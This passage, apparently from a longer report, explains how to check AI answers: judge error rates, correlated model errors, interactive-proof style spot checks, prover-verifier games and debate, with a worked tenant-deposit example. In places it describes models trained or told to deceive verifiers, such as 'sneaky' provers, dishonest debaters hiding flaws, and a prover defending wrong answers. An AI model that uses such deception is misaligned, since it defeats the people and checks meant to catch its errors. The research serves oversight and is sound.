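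A proof of inference is useful when someone has a reason to switch models or alter the output. Infobae lists four uses that Anthropic suggests: letting outside evaluators confirm that the public gets the model they tested, detecting a compromised server, showing which model did a security analysis, and helping regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. Few ordinary users will want to pay 50 times as much for a reply, so occasional audits seem more practical for now.

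A proof of average accuracy suits a hospital that is buying a diagnostic model, or a regulator that has to check many companies' claims on a small budget. It can also complement a proof of inference. If an auditor has certified that the committed model is 90% accurate, and Bob's reply comes with a proof that this model produced it, he can be confident that the model he used scored 90% in the audit. He still has to decide whether his question resembles the ones in the audit. If the reply instead came with a proof that the answer is correct, as from a self-proving model, he would not need to know which model produced it or how accurate that model was.

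## Reviewing an answer when no exact check exists

When an answer has no proof and no program can check it, a second model or a person usually reads it and judges whether it seems right.

### What a judge adds

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 of them right. A judge passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones pass. Of the answers that pass, 95% are right, up from 80%, but the judge also rejects 40 right answers.

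The 95% is again an average over questions. Suppose Bob's question is one of the unusual ones, on which the model is right 18% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers to it, the same judge would pass 171 right ones and 164 wrong ones, so only 51% of the passed answers would be right. The 51% assumes that the judge does as well on unusual questions as on the rest. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model and passes 90% of the wrong answers, it passes 738 wrong answers along with the 171 right ones. Only 19% of the passed answers are then right, barely more than the 18% without a judge.

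Unlike a soundness error, the judge's 20% is an average over wrong answers, so asking the judge again may not help. If the judge always passes the same fifth of them and always rejects the rest, a second reading will pass the 40 wrong answers that the first one passed.

### How often judges are wrong

Judges do best when they can compare an answer with a correct one, but Bob has no official answer to give his judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model given the official answers graded another model's replies to legal questions. It passed 85% of the replies that human raters considered right and 3% of those they considered wrong, so nearly 99% of the replies it passed were right.

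High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on hard cases. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) were right 96% to 97% of the time overall, but only 62% to 66% of the time on ambiguous cases. With the simplest prompt, ambiguous cases made up about 8% of all cases but 88% of the errors. Four in five of all errors were too lenient. A longer prompt reduced that share to about half, but the number of errors rose from 406 to 475. The three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, also tended to be lenient. In 60% to 65% of their errors, they accepted a wrong answer.

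A small audit of a judge can be falsely reassuring. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a model graded answers to questions about the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 decisions in a sample. This result is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 5.8%. It may be even weaker evidence that the judge catches wrong answers. If only ten of the 50 answers were wrong, a judge that passes a quarter of all wrong answers would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all ten.

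Someone who knows a judge's error rates can correct an average for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the judge passes a share

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ).

A pass rate of 60% therefore implies a true accuracy of 50%. At high accuracy, the pass rate is too low instead, and a model that is 90% accurate gets a pass rate of 84%. The correction improves the estimate for the whole set of answers, but not for any one of them.

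People make mistakes as judges too, and a model's help can reduce those mistakes or add to them. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. In earlier research, people found more flaws in a text when they had a model's critique of it.

### Mistakes that models share

A judge from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

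*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are both wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be more likely to match those of the model it is judging.

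Panels of judges have the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a panel of three language models with a different kind of model that also scored answers against set criteria. That model was confidently wrong on 84 items, and the panel's median gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

People usually average several models' numerical answers in the hope that the errors will cancel out. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If the three models' errors are equally variable, averaging them reduces the variance by only 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because unpredictable events surprise every forecaster, but the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level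 Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unknown quantities on four sets of questions. Averaging small models reduced their consistent errors by a factor of between 1.00 (no reduction) and 1.65, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of 2.8 to 3.9.

A developer with some labelled questions can measure the overlap before choosing a judge. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs two models several times on each question and pairs every run of one with every run of the other. Among the pairs in which at least one model is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is B, and each model runs five times. The first answers C three times and B twice, and the second answers C twice and B three times. Both are right in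 six of the 25 pairs, which leaves 19 in which at least one is wrong. Both answer C in six of those 19, so the overlap is 32%.

### A bound for one claim from many small checks

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) have a person make many small checks rather than give one overall verdict on a whole argument. They bound the probability that the person accepts a false claim, however the model argues for it. Their running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts.

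1. Fix the claim and choose δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting it if it is false. Start an evidence value at 1.
2. Choose a check and ask the model for the details it needs, such as the times of two sessions with the same speaker.
3. Carry out the check against the original records. If it fails, reject the claim.
4. If it passes, divide the evidence value by b, an upper limit on the probability that a false claim would have passed.
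5. Accept the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ. If time runs out first, reject it.

The task has to supply the numbers behind b. Let q be the largest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. Then

b = 1 − c(1 − q).

If the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence value by 1/b with probability at most b, and otherwise the review ends in rejection. The expected evidence value therefore never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of values, the probability that the evidence value ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound holds even if the model adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far.

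Suppose q is 1/2, c is 98% and δ is 5%, so the evidence value has to reach 20. Each pass divides it by 0.51, which gives 14.8 after four passes and 29 after five, so the claim needs five passes.

The reviewer should also accept true claims. The chance that it does depends partly on a third number, a, which is the lowest probability that an honest model supplies what the check needs. With a = 99%, a true claim passes all five checks with probability at least (0.99 × 0.98)⁵ ≈ 86%. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also increases the chance that a true one fails by accident. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, any fixed number of checks from 2 to 11 keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%.

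The value of c is the hardest to justify. It has to hold for every reply the model might send, including accurate but confusingly laid out ones, so an average success rate among reviewers isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people, and they assumed the values of c in their examples.

Assumptions about how demanding a calculation is for a person can decide which checking method looks better. In one example, a person checks a product of two 20 × 20 matrices and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer. Five rounds of Freivalds's check limit that chance to 3.3%, while multiplying the matrices out once limits it only to 6.2%, because the person may make a mistake in the longer calculation. If the longer calculation is half as demanding as the example assumes, its limit falls to 3.4% and both methods meet the target.

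### Why random checks work badly on the schedule

Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and violates one. A reviewer who picks a requirement at random each time, with repeats allowed, misses the violation with probability 19/20 on each check. The probability of missing it on all n checks is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Checking each requirement once would find the violation in about a third as many checks. A reviewer who picks at random but avoids repeats would still have to check 19 of the 20 to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%.

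Human error makes the random method even worse by comparison. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least 99%, the random method needs 60 passes, and a true claim survives them all with probability at least 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%. With 20 exhaustive checks, a true claim survives with probability at least 82%, and the risk of accepting a false one is at most 1%.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for 100 requirements. With a δ of 5% and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, acceptance takes 332 passes. It takes 1,663 passes if the reviewer checks a random requirement in only a fifth of the rounds and follows up suspicions in the rest, because nobody can predict how often the follow-up questions would expose a conflict. They acknowledge that checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would settle the claim.

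The number of passes depends on the share of the checks that a false claim must fail, not on how many checks there are.

| Share of checks that a false claim fails | Passes needed for a 5% risk, with no human error |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 11 |
| 1/10 | 29 |
| 1/20 | 59 |
| 1/100 | 299 |

Random local checks are useful only when a false claim must fail many of them. A wrong matrix product fails at least half of the possible checks in Freivalds's algorithm, however large the matrices are. But a single clash can make a schedule wrong, and a single false step can make an argument wrong, so the reviewer then has to check everything or find another way to locate the error.

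### Simulations with a model as the reviewer

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, most of them from their earlier paper *Trust but Verify*, in which a second model replaces the reviewer. The first model, the prover, gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. The second, the verifier, accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover can reply or change its answer. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

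The verifier has no prescribed checks and no evidence threshold, so the bound above does not apply. The simulations test only whether accepted answers are right more often than the others. They use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many academic fields.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
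|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 |

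On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the first two pairs. The Gemini verifier added little because it rejected nearly half of the right answers. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be due to chance. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Even with the strongest pair, 41% of the accepted answers on this exam were wrong.

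The exact figures are uncertain. For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, *Trust but Verify* reports that 77% of answers were accepted and 84.2% of those were correct. The later paper reports that 55% were accepted and 93.5% of those were correct.

In another test, the prover had the right answer but was told to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, and 18 when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. These rates apply to two particular ways of cheating, and a prover trained to deceive this verifier might succeed more often.

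Questioning an answer can expose mistakes that repeated sampling misses. *Trust but Verify* found 12 GPQA questions on which Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times, and the verifier did not accept 8 of these answers. When all eight answers agreed and the verifier accepted the answer, it was right 96.3% of the time, but only 54% of the questions met both conditions.

### Training models to write answers that a judge can check

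A developer can also train the prover to make its answers easier to judge. Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games for this purpose in 2021 and tested them on yes-or-no questions. Kirchner and colleagues extended the idea to school maths problems in 2024. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while a larger prover learns two roles. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

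Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful solutions became easier to check for people with limited time. But the prover was only 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained just to be right. They called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover in two. A solver first learns to get the right answer. A translator then learns to rewrite the solver's work so that the verifier can check it, without changing the final answer. On 1,024 test problems the solver was 57.0% accurate, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The translator keeps the solver's mistakes, so about 43% of its solutions give reasoning for a wrong answer, and a user needs the verifier to reject those.

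Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They suggest that the ordinary prover may also have done badly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

Kim and Lee prove that the game gives a per-input guarantee at an exact equilibrium, where the verifier accepts every right answer from the translator and rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. This equilibrium requires a verifier that never misclassifies a solution it receives and a sneaky translator that would find any wrong solution that could pass. Training only approximates this equilibrium. In the second round of the experiment, the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions than in the first, but it still found them.

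### Debate

Random checks do badly on the schedule because the reviewer doesn't know where the violation is. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second model with an incentive to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give a version in which the judge has little to do even if the argument is very long:

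1. The first model writes out every step of its argument.
2. The second model points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, the second model wins, and otherwise the first does.

For the schedule, the second model names the two sessions that clash, so the organiser makes one comparison instead of 20. Debate also works for the legal contract that ruled out random checks in Chen and colleagues' work, because the second model can point to the one bad passage.

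This protocol's guarantee applies to each claim. If the claim is false, an honest and capable second model wins whatever the first model writes, and if it is true, an honest first model wins. The guarantee depends on the judge being right about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define correctness by human judgement and leave open what happens when people are wrong about some steps. Chen and colleagues object that debate also needs two equally able and properly motivated models, at least one of them honest, which may not be realistic.

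People often disagree about a step, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study because it estimates that three in four people would find a serious flaw in it. If the other model objects, a sample of people judge the study, and the first model wins if close to three in four of them find a serious flaw.

This version works only if small shifts in people's judgements have a limited effect on the result. If each probability shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times that amount, and the number of judgements needed grows with K². Because the constants are large, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step even with K = 1, although a version of the proof checked in Lean uses different constants.

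A contract with 1,000 passages that must all be acceptable has a much larger K. If the chance that a judge approves each passage falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 are approved falls to 37%, so K is above 600. Having people read the whole contract would be far cheaper.

People judge disputes only while the models are training. When someone uses the trained system, the second model still looks for flaws, but the user trusts the first model's answer if the second doesn't object. Bob would depend on the second model finding any mistake in his particular answer, with no bound on how often it misses mistakes.

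The second model may also detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the wrong step. Barnes (2020) reported experiments in which dishonest debaters split easy questions into parts so difficult that their opponents could not locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second model's task. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one of the smaller claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither model can find it, the estimator can give all the smaller claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show which probability is wrong.

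However, a correct argument also loses if it depends on the exact probabilities of many smaller claims. The estimator wins against false arguments on average over the questions, so this protocol gives no bound for a single question. The paper's main theorem was originally wrong because of how the paper defined sensitivity to these probabilities, and three of the co-authors later found and corrected the error.

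Experiments with human and model judges give debate some support. Several compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions the model. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates. In one study with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A user who questions a single chatbot is in much the same position as these judges.

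| Method | Does it limit false acceptance for each claim? | What it assumes about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, or a panel | No, only on average | Does as well on this claim as on the test cases |
| Many small checks | Yes, if a false claim has a known chance of failing each one | Carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability |
| Prover-verifier game | Only at an exact equilibrium | Never misclassifies a solution |
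| Debate with every step written out | Yes, if the opponent is honest and can find the wrong step | Is right about the disputed step |
| Prover-estimator debate | No, only on average | Is right about the smaller claims that reach the judge |

### A procedure for reviewing one answer

Few users can meet the conditions for a bound on a whole answer, but many answers contain parts that they can check exactly. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her landlord must return her $1,200 deposit. The model answers that he owes her $1,205.92, including interest. She could review the answer as follows:

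1. Save the answer and review that version. If the model changes it, start again, because earlier checks may no longer apply.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. Use the question and the original documents as well as the model's own list, which may leave out the weakest claim.
3. Add any claims that the answer relies on but does not state, including that the conclusion follows from the rest. Every separate claim can be true and the conclusion still wrong.
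4. Check everything that has an exact check, using the original sources. If a claim consists of a short list of requirements, check all of them.
5. Give the remaining claims to a judge with relevant knowledge and access to the documents. Ask a different model for the strongest objection to each, and check any error it identifies.
6. Record how each claim was checked, what the result was and what nobody checked.

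| Claim | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The lease requires the landlord to return the deposit within 30 days | Read the clause | Confirmed |
| He is 45 days late | Compare the dates in the lease, the handover record and the bank statement | Confirmed |
| Interest at the lease's rate of 4% a year comes to $5.92 | Calculate 1,200 × 0.04 × 45/365 | Confirmed |
| The stain on the carpet is ordinary wear, so he may not deduct anything for it | Ask someone who handles such disputes | Judged likely |
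| No local law overrides these terms of the lease | None | Unchecked |

Splitting an answer into parts for review has its own risks. In a 2020 experiment, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Someone should therefore also read the whole answer.

If several claims depend on judgement, their risks add up. Suppose nine of an answer's twelve claims pass exact checks, and the other three each have a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15%, whether or not the errors are related. But each 5% is an average from similar claims, and a claim that nobody checked has no such figure. In the tenant's case, the arithmetic is certain, but she should check the local law before she takes the landlord to court.
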